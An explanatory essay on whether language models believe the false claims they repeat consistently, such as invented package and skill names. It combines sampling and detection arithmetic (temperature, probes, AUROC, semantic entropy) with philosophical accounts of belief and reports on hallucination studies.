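# Do language models believe their stable fabrications?

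## What a stable fabrication is and how it is studied

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions fluently whether or not the answer is true. Researchers usually call the false answers hallucinations. Many change when someone repeats the question, but some stay the same. For example, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Skills That Don't Exist*, asked models to recommend a "skill", a small bundle of instructions that teaches an AI agent one task and that developers download from public registries. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes recommended skills that nobody has published, and it gave its most frequent invented name in 78% of repeated requests.

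The same pattern is clearer in the names that models invent for software packages, the ready-made pieces of code that programmers install by name. Spracklen and colleagues took prompts that had produced invented package names and re-ran each one ten times. According to a summary by the security company Socket, 43 percent of the invented names came back all ten times and 39 percent never came back.

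A stable fabrication is a specific false claim of this kind that a model repeats across random samples and rewordings of the question. The word "fabrication" does not imply intent here. Whether the model in any sense believes the claim is an open question, and repetition alone is not enough to answer it.

Invented names suit this research because anyone can look them up, though the checking still requires care. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, found that 3.6 to 5.0 percent of the package mentions in code from five recent models referred to packages that did not exist. A name counted as absent only if two separate lookups failed in two rounds at least twelve hours apart. An earlier version of the study, which relied on static lists, had reported 127 names that all five models invented. The live check reduced the count to 104, and 26 of the earlier entries were correct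 code in which a module's name differs from its package's name. An incomplete list can therefore make a consistent, correct answer look like a stable fabrication.

### Three accounts of why the claim returns

On the **noise account**, a false answer is a random draw from several candidates, and the model has no reason to favour any of them. The model has stored nothing about a suitable skill, dozens of plausible names would fit, and it produces one of them. Sampling again or rewording the question should then produce a different name. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats incompatible answers to one question as a sign that the model has no stable belief, but it does not follow that a stable answer reveals a belief.

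According to the **association account**, a model makes the claim because it has learned a strong link between words or entities, and its other judgements need not depend on that link. Many of the invented skill names look like products of such links. Some, such as "visual-studio-code" and "ublock-origin", are the names of well-known software, and others are generic phrases such as "file-system-operations". The security company Aikido describes an invented package, "react-codeshift", that blends two real ones, jscodeshift and react-codemod. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to separate "associated" hallucinations, which come from spurious links learned in training, from "unassociated" ones, which have no grounding in what the model has stored. If the account is right, the model should repeat the claim when it is resampled or when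 the prompt is reworded but keeps the cue, and should make the claim less often once the cue is gone. The claim should also have little effect on the model's other answers. For example, the model might recommend a skill but leave it out when asked in a separate conversation what the registry offers.

(The "react-codeshift" case is weaker evidence of repetition than it looks. The name first appeared in a single batch of 47 machine-written skills and spread from there, so its later appearances may be copies of one invention.)

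The **belief account** holds that the model treats the false claim as it treats the facts it has right, in its answers, reasoning and internal state. The most natural candidates are errors that people share. For example, chatbots have often asserted that a seahorse emoji exists. In a post quoted by duncan.dev, Theia Vogel suggests that either many people in the training data think so or the models generalise from the many other sea animals that do have an emoji. (The claim is false of the emoji people describe, although Emojipedia's *The Seahorse Emoji WAS Real (But Not the One You Remember)* (2026) reports the discovery of an older one.) A model that believed in an invented skill would name it, build plans on it, reject statements that conflict with it, and abandon it under challenge no more readily than it abandons the claim that Paris is the capital of France.

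The association account and the belief account both predict that a model will repeat its fabrications, so repetition can be evidence against the noise account but cannot distinguish between the other two. Distinguishing them depends on what else in the model changes with the claim. Different accounts may also fit different cases. A model may have picked up the claim that a seahorse emoji exists in the same way it picks up ordinary facts, and still produce skill names by association.

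### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, often three or four characters long. At each step the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The program then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it.

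Picking at random in proportion to the probabilities is called sampling. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly the pick leans towards the front-runners:

probability of token i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At temperature T = 1, the program uses the model's probabilities as they are. Lower values exaggerate the differences between them, and T = 0 is shorthand for always taking the most likely token, which researchers call greedy decoding.

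Greedy decoding (temperature 0) makes a model repeat even a pure guess. Suppose someone asks for the birth year of an obscure engraver, and the model puts 12 percent probability on 1843 and a little under 10 percent on each of nine other years, treating each year as one token for simplicity. At temperature 0 the model answers 1843 every time. At temperature 1 it answers 1843 about one time in eight, and at 0.5 about one time in seven. The answers at temperature 0 would be the same if the model had put 99 percent on 1843, because greedy decoding always picks the most probable token.

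In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how repetition falls as temperature rises. They took wrong answers to which a model had given an average token probability of at least 0.95 and drew ten new samples for each question. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, the same wrong name persisted in 100 percent of cases at temperature 0, 68 percent at 0.7 and 44 percent at 1.0. The result at temperature 0 is uninformative, but 44 percent at 1.0 is far more than we would see if the model chose evenly among candidate names. However, the researchers had selected these errors for high confidence.

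Studies of repeated errors therefore sample at temperatures above zero, and the temperature they choose affects what they find. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) take the greedy answer plus 15 samples at temperature 0.5. They call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if all 16 responses mean the same thing, which they test by checking whether the responses entail each other. If a model gives a wrong one-token answer a probability of 90 percent and a single rival 10 percent, all 15 samples would match the wrong answer about 21 percent of the time at temperature 1 (0.9 to the fifteenth power). At temperature 0.5, the 9 to 1 odds become 81 to 1, and all 15 would match about 83 percent of the time.

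Passing the test shows that the model strongly favours an answer, but not that it favours the answer for a reason. Developers first train a base model to predict text and then "post-train" it to behave as an assistant. Huang and colleagues found that, on the same 22,267 factual questions, post-trained models gave 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers at 0.95 confidence or above as their base versions did. When a base model spreads its probability over several answers, the post-trained version often puts nearly all of it on one. Some stable fabrications may therefore be guesses that post-training has made more probable, so the noise account is compatible with more repetition than its name suggests.

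### Reading the model's internal state

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, 32 in Mistral-7B, before producing each token. At each layer, it computes a hidden state for each position in the text, which is a list of typically thousands of numbers. If a model treated its stable fabrications as facts, we would expect their hidden states to resemble those of the facts it gets right.

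The usual instrument for checking this is a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes one hidden state h and returns a number between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The product w·h multiplies each number in h by its own weight and adds up the results, b is a constant, and the sigmoid function σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. For a toy hidden state h = (2, −1), with weights w = (0.5, 1.5) and b = 0.2, the total is 1 − 1.5 + 0.2 = −0.3, and p is about 0.43. To fit w and b, researchers collect many answers, label each one true or false, and adjust both until p is high for the false answers and low for the true ones (or the other way round), leaving the model unchanged. A successful probe shows that truth or falsity can be read from the hidden state, but not whether the model uses that information. The probe may also have learned something peculiar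 to its training questions. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier of this type and found that it performed worse on datasets other than the one it was trained on.

Researchers commonly score such detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. For example, if a probe gives three wrong answers the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three right answers 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, there are nine pairs of a wrong answer and a right one. The first wrong answer scores higher than all three right answers, and the other two each score higher than two, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

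An AUROC over all errors can hide a detector's complete failure on the stable ones. If four fifths of a model's errors vary from sample to sample, and a detector scores 0.9 on those but 0.5, or chance, on the stable fifth, its overall AUROC is still 0.82. Tan and colleagues avoid this by testing the two groups separately, each with the same number of correct answers.

A high score may also reflect information available from the model's outputs alone. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) first built a strong detector from output information, then added hidden states, which raised the AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and by 0.039 on multiple choice. Evidence about belief from inside the model therefore has to be judged by how much it adds to what the outputs already show.

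### One word with three meanings, and two kinds of repetition

"Confabulation" is a confusing term in this literature. Farquhar and colleagues use it for claims that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C (correct) and sometimes KRAS G12D (incorrect). They exclude errors that a model makes consistently because its training data were wrong. A stable fabrication cannot be a confabulation in this sense.

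*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in nearly the opposite sense, for a confident error that no tested rewording, instruction or sampling setting corrects.

Both senses borrow from medicine. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, cite a clinical definition in which a patient produces a false memory without intending to deceive, and another, adapted to language models, which adds that the speaker does not recognise the mistake. This section uses "confabulation" in the clinical sense of a false statement that fills a gap in knowledge, made without intent to deceive and without awareness that it is false. This definition does not specify how often the statement recurs, so it leaves open whether stable fabrications are confabulations. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, avoid the word, partly to avoid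 making claims about what a model knows.

The other confusion is between being wrong every time and giving the same wrong answer every time. Suppose a painter was born in Dijon, but a model answers Lyon, then Nantes, then Lille. The model is wrong each time, but it repeats no single claim that it could believe. If it answers Lyon every time, there is such a claim. Studies often use words like "persistent" or "consistent" for both cases, and their labels differ in what they require.

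| Label | What varies between trials | What must repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistent error (Tan and colleagues) | random sampling, with one wording | the same wrong meaning in all 16 responses |
| Prompt-agnostic error (Ganesh and colleagues) | the format of a multiple-choice prompt | mostly the same wrong option |
| Confabulation (Kim and colleagues) | wording, instructions and sampling settings | failure to give the right answer or to express doubt; the wrong answers may differ |

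*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) uses the term "stubborn hallucination" when a model converges on one incorrect fact across several samples, which is close to the self-consistent error. None of these labels exactly matches a stable fabrication, which must keep its content under both resampling and rewording.

Ganesh and colleagues set their threshold at a 0.8 chance that two randomly chosen prompt formats yield the same option, which a model reaches when roughly nine in ten formats agree. They illustrate the difference between changing and stable answers with a medical question about a pregnant woman who may have Lyme disease. When they shuffled the order of the options, Llama3-8B switched from one drug to another, while the post-trained version, Llama3-8B-Instruct, always chose tetracycline, which carries known risks in pregnancy. A benchmark that asks the question only once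 records the same error for both models. Multiple choice also makes repeated wrong answers more likely, because the model has only a few options. A true-or-false question has only one wrong answer, so a model that is always wrong gives the same wrong answer every time.

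## What it would take for a model to believe something

On the belief account, a model treats a false claim the same way it treats the facts it has right. Philosophers disagree about what belief requires. Some consider only how a system behaves or would behave. Others ask whether attributing a belief to the system helps predict its behaviour, and still others look for a particular kind of internal state. A stable fabrication could therefore count as a belief by one of these standards but not by another.

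### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

A disposition is a tendency to do something under certain conditions, as glass tends to break when struck. On the dispositional view, a belief is only a bundle of such tendencies. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, gives the example of someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. This person calls them hideous if asked, refuses to wear them, feels revolted at the sight of them and thinks less of a friend's taste for wearing them. On this view, anything with the right pattern of tendencies has the belief, whatever kind of brain or mechanism supports the pattern.

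Some of these tendencies are tendencies to have conscious experiences, and it is doubtful that language models have any. Schwitzgebel therefore defines a thinner notion, "belief*", which leaves consciousness out. A model believes* a claim P if it

- consistently outputs P, or words to the same effect, when someone asks about P directly;
- frequently outputs P when P bears on something else it is writing;
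- rarely denies P, professes ignorance of it, or denies what plainly follows from it;
- commonly draws the conclusions that P supports, when they matter to the text it is producing;
- keeps these tendencies fairly stable unless it meets new evidence against P.

A stable fabrication meets the first condition almost by definition, but whether it meets the other four is an open question. For example, a model that believed* that a seahorse emoji exists would include the seahorse when listing sea animals that have an emoji, and would mark "no emoji shows a seahorse" as false. It would also treat the emoji as having a code point, the number computers use to identify a character.

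People are inconsistent too, so Schwitzgebel does not require perfect consistency. Models are consistent enough about Paris being the capital of France, but they did worse on the periodic table. In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element stands two places to the right of manganese. The model first answered iron, with atomic number 27, then listed iron as number 26 and concluded that the answer was cobalt. Each sentence sounds confident, but together they don't express a single view of where iron belongs.

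One of these conditions is easy to test. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used triples such as "birds have wings", "a blackbird is a bird" and "blackbirds have wings", and checked whether models that said yes to the first two statements also said yes to the third. Models did this to varying degrees, with no clear trend. A model that says yes to everything would get full marks, so the test also needs questions whose right answer is no. With those added, it also works for a false premise, because a model that believes the premise should accept what follows from it and reject what conflicts with it.

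### Belief as a way to predict behaviour

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, quote Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's definition, which says that a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. This view, called interpretationism, goes back to the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. In a passage quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Dennett wrote that a system whose behaviour we can predict well in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Lederman and Mahowald (2024) point out in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that the view doesn't require the system to be conscious or to have any particular internal counterpart of the belief.

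Interpretationism differs from the dispositional view mainly in emphasis, but it highlights a practical difficulty. An observer has to assign beliefs and desires together, and several pairings can explain the same output. A model that recommends a nonexistent skill may believe the skill exists and aim to help, or it may have no view about whether the skill exists and aim only to produce something that looks like an answer. To tell these apart, the observer needs a situation in which they lead to different actions. Suppose the user explains that a wrong name will break an automated installation, while "I don't know" will do no harm. A model that believes the skill exists should still name it, while a model that only aims to satisfy the user has a reason to hedge.

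The prediction need only be good enough, so belief comes in degrees here as well. (For the most capable models that Smolin and Wilder tested, one inferred number per case predicted answers and decisions across 16 different prompts.)

Some philosophers avoid the question of whether this amounts to real belief. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers credits models with "quasi-beliefs". According to Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Chalmers uses the interpretationist definition to give a new word its meaning, not as a theory of belief. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) goes a little further, arguing that our everyday practice of ascribing beliefs gives us some reason to ascribe them to models, though further evidence could overturn that reason. It argues for more caution in ascribing consciousness.

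For a stable fabrication, it matters little whether we use the word "belief" or "quasi-belief". If attributing either one to the model only helps us predict that it will say the same sentence again, a record of its past answers would work just as well.

### Belief as an internal state

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that researchers can find a model's beliefs from its behaviour alone. Economists elicit people's beliefs by paying them for good bets, but a model can't be paid. When they wrote, models' behaviour also consisted almost entirely of text, although models that act as agents now provide more behaviour to observe. But researchers can read and alter every number inside an open model. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses when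 choosing what to write. They propose four criteria, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the representation is mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer. The task is similar to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where the interpreter starts with simple questions, such as whether it is raining, and leaves subjects like monetary policy for later. Accuracy alone is too weak a test, because on any list of settled facts "true" coincides with other properties, such as "easy to verify online" or "accepted by most Westerners". A probe may have learned one of those instead, and some accurate probes failed when researchers added negated sentences.

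Coherence covers consistency, paraphrase and logical combination. If the representation marks "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" as true, it should also mark the two joined by "and" as true. It should mark "The cup is to the right of the dog" the same way as "the dog is to the left of the cup". If it encodes credences instead, a statement with a credence of 0.9 should have a negation with a credence of 0.1. You can check this without knowing the right answer. The number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, so the credences for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. However, a representation of what most people believe could pass many of these checks.

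Uniformity means that one way of reading the representation works across subjects. A method that works for the sizes of numbers but fails for the locations of cities does not qualify. Herrmann and Levinstein describe this as a practical requirement. A model might track truth differently for each subject, and would then have beliefs in some sense but no single representation of truth. Researchers could not then fit a probe on facts about cities and trust its output on a sentence about an invented skill.

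The last criterion is use, which means that the model has to rely on the representation. In a hypothetical example, a model learns that it is raining and chooses to take an umbrella rather than a newspaper or an apple. Researchers then alter the hidden state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that it reads as false. If the model now chooses the newspaper, that is evidence that the representation guided its answer.

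Whether models have representations at all is a separate dispute. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) surveys the main philosophical theories of representation and argues that models meet their key conditions. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that methods for reading beliefs from a model's internals are too fragile unless behaviour anchors them. This is a serious problem for stable fabrications, where a probe's reading is supposed to differ from the facts.

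### When the claim is false

None of these standards rules out false beliefs. Schwitzgebel imagines a robot that assists a nurse and has left some pills in a drawer. Someone moves them while it is away. When the pills are due, the robot rolls to the drawer, and if asked on the way, it says the pills are there. When it finds the drawer empty, it asks whether somebody moved them. A false belief that the pills are in the drawer explains all of this behaviour, and an interpretationist would ascribe it to the robot for that reason.

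The accuracy requirement applies to the representation as a whole, so it does not rule out a stable fabrication. Suppose a probe agrees with the facts on 970 out of 1,000 well-known statements. The other 30 do not disqualify the representation, and some of them may be the model's false beliefs. Davidson similarly argued that we can only make sense of a person's errors against a background of mostly true beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the training data, but rejected the idea because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should reasonably have picked up from the internet.

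A more serious difficulty is that when a probe reads "true" on a false claim, the model may represent the claim as true, or the probe may have picked up something else, such as how familiar the sentence is. Accuracy can't distinguish these explanations, because either way the probe gets one reading wrong. The other criteria help. Familiarity is a less likely explanation if the reading holds under paraphrase and reverses when the sentence is negated. If pushing the hidden state towards "false" also makes the model stop asserting the claim and stop building on it, the model was probably relying on that state.

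### Whether a text predictor can aim at truth

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has made the familiar objection that a bare language model does not really know anything because it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans still track the truth in some domains. Tracking the truth could likewise help a model predict text.

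Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) develop a subtler version of the objection in *Are Language Models Rational?*. They grant that models represent the world, but ask whether any of these representations are beliefs. A false belief is defective, whatever other benefits it brings, whereas there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant. The standard for the internal states of a model trained only on text is how well they help predict the next token. If many people write that a seahorse emoji exists, a model that represents the emoji as real will predict their sentences well. The representation is false but not defective by the standard of the model's training, so on this argument it is not a belief.

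Hofweber and colleagues think the argument works only for models trained purely to predict text. Developers can reward truthful answers during post-training, and the internal states this training favours may then have truth as their standard. Connecting the model to a camera, or choosing its training text for truthfulness, could have the same effect. They acknowledge that human raters reward what they believe is true, which weakens this reply. The weakness matters most for errors that people share, since a rater who wrongly remembers a seahorse emoji will reward the model for agreeing.

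Results from Huang and colleagues suggest that post-training can also turn a guess into a stable fabrication. If a false claim becomes stable only after post-training, its stability is poor evidence that the model believes it.

Whether or not beliefs need the right standard of correctness, a representation can be useful for prediction because it tracks what people write, which differs from the truth wherever a misconception is common. A model that distinguishes what people write from what is true could report that many people remember a seahorse emoji and add that they are wrong.

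For models that do aim at truth, Hofweber and colleagues offer a way to measure credence. They ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting and of all the ways of dissenting:

credence(p) = assent(p) / (assent(p) + dissent(p))

Suppose p is the claim that a seahorse emoji exists, and the model assigns probability 0.60 to "yes" and its equivalents, 0.15 to "no" and its equivalents, and 0.25 to evasive replies. Leaving out the evasive replies, its credence in p is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.8. Suppose the same method gives a credence of 0.6 in "no seahorse emoji exists". The two credences add up to 1.4, but the probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1.

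Incoherence of this kind is a defect in anything that aims at truth. A standard measure of inaccuracy, the Brier score, adds up the squared distances between the credences and the truth values, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The pair (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40 if the emoji exists and 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80 if it does not. The coherent pair (0.6, 0.4) scores 0.32 and 0.72, so it is closer to the truth either way. The philosopher James Joyce proved that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival that beats it in this way. The example also shows why a high credence in a fabrication means little until researchers have asked about its negation. The model may just be inclined to say yes. (Hofweber and colleagues call what they measure "revealed belief", because the method fails for a model that answers contrary to what it believes.)

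### The role-play objection

Shanahan has also described chatbots as role-playing characters. According to Dung and Thormann (2026), such views share the idea that a model's outputs resemble the behaviour of a certain character. On these views, it is useful to describe the outputs in terms of what the character believes and wants, although the model itself has no genuine mental states.

On this view, a model fabricates because it is playing a character. A helpful expert would know the name of a suitable skill, so the model makes one up, much as a novelist makes up a street name. This explains why a model can sound confident about something it has stored no information about, but not why it keeps giving the same name when many others would fit the role. Something else must select the name, and that could be a learned association.

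Even if beliefs belong only to the character, we can still ask whether the character treats the invented skill as it treats facts about Paris. Ward and colleagues, inspired by Shanahan, define traits purely by behaviour. They call a trait "stationary" if it stays the same during an interaction and "reflective" if it mirrors the model's earlier behaviour in that interaction. They found that truthfulness was roughly stationary in some contexts and reflective in others. A false claim that a model repeats only because it has already made that claim in the same conversation would be reflective, and would be little evidence of what the model treats as fact elsewhere.

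### Whose belief it would be

A belief needs a holder, and there are several candidates. One is the trained network, whose weights stay the same from one conversation to the next. Chalmers argues that users talk instead to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, suggest that a network learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

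Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's probability estimates depend on the individual conversation. They had two models reason about uncertain questions, such as how likely it was that a certain player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf. For each case they sampled several passages of reasoning, and then several probability estimates from each passage. Typically about half of the variation in the estimates for one case depended on which passage the model was continuing. So the model's estimates shifted as it reasoned, and it could reach different views in two conversations. We expect less variation for a simple fact the model has memorised.

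By definition, a stable fabrication recurs across random samples, including those from new conversations that share only the question. A belief confined to one conversation cannot explain this, so the remaining candidates are the network and the persona. Researchers could test between them by keeping the question and changing the character, for example by having the model continue an encyclopedia article instead of answering as the Assistant. If the claim persists across characters that have no special reason to make it, it probably comes from something stored in the network. If it appears only when the model answers as the Assistant, the persona is the better candidate, although changing the character may also have removed a cue that prompted the claim.

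### What each account predicts

These standards yield four tests. The first two come from Schwitzgebel's conditions, which require that the model repeat the fabrication across samples and wordings and that it give the fabrication up only in response to new evidence. The third is whether the model uses the fabrication, which is important on all three standards and can show in the model's inferences and actions or in what happens when researchers alter a hidden state. The fourth, which matters mainly on the representational standard, is whether the model represents the fabrication internally the way it represents known facts. Each test should compare fabrications both with facts the model has right and with answers that are plainly guesses, because even a known fact may give way under enough pressure. The third test should best distinguish belief from association.

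| Test | Noise account | Association account | Belief account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability: does the claim return across samples and wordings? | It varies, unless post-training has concentrated the probability on one guess | It returns while the cue is in the prompt and becomes rarer without it | It returns however the question is worded |
| Resistance: does it survive challenge? | The model drops it as readily as any other guess | The model may withdraw it, then repeat it when the cue appears in a new conversation | The model keeps it as firmly as a known fact, and gives it up for equally strong evidence |
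| Use: do other answers and actions depend on it? | No | Only where the same cue is present | Yes: inferences, plans and denials fit the claim |
| Internal likeness: do its hidden states resemble those of known facts? | No, they resemble those of other guesses | Partly: the model may recall the subject in the same way without representing the claim as true | Yes, and altering them changes the model's other answers too |

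## Whether the claim survives resampling and rewording

Researchers can test the noise account by drawing more samples from the same prompt, or by rewording the prompt without changing the question. They need both checks because some wrong answers appear in every sample of one prompt but disappear when the wording changes.

### What fifteen matching samples establish

In Tan and colleagues' test, 15 samples at temperature 0.5 must all match the greedy answer. If each sample independently matches it with probability p, all 15 match with probability p^15.

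| Probability per sample at temperature 0.5 | Chance that all 15 match | Probability of the same answer at temperature 1, if it has one rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3.5% | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 46% | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 86% | 0.91 |

An answer with a probability below about 0.82 counts as self-consistent less than 5 percent of the time, and one with a probability of 0.95 does so slightly less than half the time.

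Passing is weaker evidence about the model's own probabilities, because sampling at temperature 0.5 squares the odds between one-token answers. This matters most when the most likely answer has many unlikely alternatives. Suppose a model gives one wrong name a probability of 0.5 and ten others 0.05 each. The odds of the first name against each alternative rise from 10 to 1 to 100 to 1, so its new probability is 100 / 110, or about 0.91. It then passes the test about 24 percent of the time. An answer can therefore count as perfectly self-consistent even though the model would give it only half the time at temperature 1.

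The test can also miss stable claims. It counts two answers as the same only if each entails the other, and "1 October 1998" entails "1998" but not the reverse. Farquhar and colleagues give an example of this failure, in which their model dated the launch of a television service sometimes to the day and sometimes to the year, and the method treated the model as uncertain. The test would also miss a stable fabrication if the model stated it in varying detail.

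### Why consistency checks miss these errors

Many error detectors rely on the idea that a model which keeps changing its answer is probably wrong. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues use for this purpose, measures how widely the sampled answers spread over different meanings. They draw ten answers to a question and group the ones that entail each other. In the simpler of their two versions, p_k is the share of answers in group k:

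semantic entropy = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k

If all ten answers mean the same thing, they form one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0. If the answers split 5, 3 and 2 over three meanings, the entropy is 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32, or about 1.03. Ten different meanings give the maximum of 2.30. An answer is more suspect when the entropy is higher. Over 30 combinations of task and model, this detector averaged an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy that ignores meaning.

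The method almost inevitably fails on self-consistent errors, because all the samples agree and the entropy is zero, which is the lowest possible score. If 90 percent of a model's right answers also have zero entropy and the other 10 percent vary a little, a self-consistent error ties with a random right answer 90 percent of the time and has lower entropy, so looks less suspect, the other 10 percent. With ties counted as half, the AUROC is 0.45. It could reach 0.5 only if every right answer were perfectly consistent too.

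Tan and colleagues compared semantic entropy with three other kinds of detector on four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, using science questions from SciQ and trivia questions from TriviaQA. The first uses the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The second, P(True), shows the model its own answer and takes the probability that it calls the answer true. The third is a probe, here a small neural network that reads the hidden state at the end of the answer. The table gives the range of AUROC over the eight combinations of model and question set.

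| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probe, same question set | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Probe, other question set | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |

All four detectors do worse on self-consistent errors, and semantic entropy falls furthest. A few of its scores are slightly above 0.5, possibly because it uses ten samples while the definition of the errors uses fifteen. Its failure is weak evidence about belief, because it follows from how the researchers selected the errors. The same is largely true of token probability, since an answer that appears in every sample usually has a high probability.

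P(True) is more informative because the model has to judge whether an answer is true. If a model judged its stable errors exactly as it judges its right answers, the AUROC would be 0.5. It was above 0.5 in all eight combinations, so the models tended to give their stable errors a lower probability of being true than their right answers. This counts against the belief account for at least some stable errors, but not necessarily for all of them. An AUROC of 0.7, for example, could come from a model that fully endorses half of its stable errors (AUROC 0.5) and clearly doubts the other half (AUROC 0.9). For Qwen2.5-14B on science questions, the AUROC was only 0.53, so P(True) hardly separated that model's stable errors from its right answers. The probes did better than P(True) in almost every case, but what they detect is a separate question.

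### How common stable errors are

Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors fell sharply with model size, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

The count can stay level while the errors behind it change, so it doesn't show that larger models hold on to particular false claims. A small model may guess among five names where a larger one settles on a single wrong name, and the larger model may correctly answer some questions that the small one consistently got wrong. Larger models may also concentrate their probability on fewer answers, which would make their remaining guesses look stable. Tan and colleagues leave the cause open, mentioning misconceptions in the training data and biases from later training as possibilities.

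Models of similar size can also differ greatly. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A. et al., 2026) compared four models on three sets of factual questions. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B write one token at a time. LLaDA and Dream are text-diffusion models, which start from a masked answer and fill it in over many steps. The researchers drew three samples per question and counted a question as wrong if none of them contained the right answer. For those questions, they measured how often at least two of the three answers matched.

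LLaDA repeated one answer in this sense in 65 to 77 percent of its errors, depending on the question set, but Dream did so in only 16 to 30 percent. The two ordinary models were close to LLaDA, at 59 to 77 percent. When asked for Charles Dickens's final, unfinished novel (*The Mystery of Edwin Drood*), LLaDA answered *Bleak House* all three times, while Dream gave three different wrong answers, one of which was *Bleak House*.

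LLaDA repeated its answers more often than Dream even on questions both models got wrong. Of these 347 questions, LLaDA alone repeated an answer on 181, and Dream alone did so on 17. So whether an error is stable depends heavily on the model, not just on how tempting the false answer is.

The size of these shares depends on the test, however. Two matches out of three is a low bar, since an answer with a probability of 0.5 clears it half the time. The matching rule also relies on shared words. When Darshan and colleagues required mutual entailment instead, LLaDA's share fell to between 20 and 44 percent and Dream's to between 7 and 20 percent. One of their examples of a repeated error is Llama saying three times that it cannot determine which cathedral the question means, which is hardly a fabrication. (Repeated refusals were rare in the two diffusion models.)

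The diffusion models' programs also have no temperature setting that researchers could use to equalize their randomness, so LLaDA's standard sampler may simply be less random than Dream's. LLaDA was also about as confident in its wrong answers to trivia questions (0.950 on average) as in its right ones (0.951). If a model is confident in nearly everything it writes, its confident repetition of a false claim is weak evidence that it believes that particular claim.

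*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), a medical study, also suggests that consistency is partly a general trait of a model. It measured how consistently models apply medical concepts in related prompts, across 440 model-concept pairs. More consistent models were more prone to a set of known medical mistakes, after controlling for medical benchmark performance. Within a single model, though, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes about that concept. If the same holds for factual questions, a stable answer deserves less weight from a model that is consistent about everything than from one whose guesses usually vary.

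### When the wording changes

Resampling a prompt keeps all of its cues, so it cannot show whether the claim depends on them. Ganesh and colleagues varied the format of multiple-choice prompts for 16 models. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, the models' overall accuracy barely changed, but most models changed their answer to more than half of the questions in at least one format. GPT-NeoX-20B, an older open model, changed its answer with the format on 52 percent of the Med-HALT questions. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the figure was 23 percent.

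Accuracy was low on both sets, but errors on Med-HALT were mostly unstable, as the noise account predicts, while errors on TruthfulQA mostly persisted through the changes. Models could be learning popular misconceptions from their training text as they learn other claims. The persistence could also arise because the question's wording, which every format keeps, strongly suggests the popular answer.

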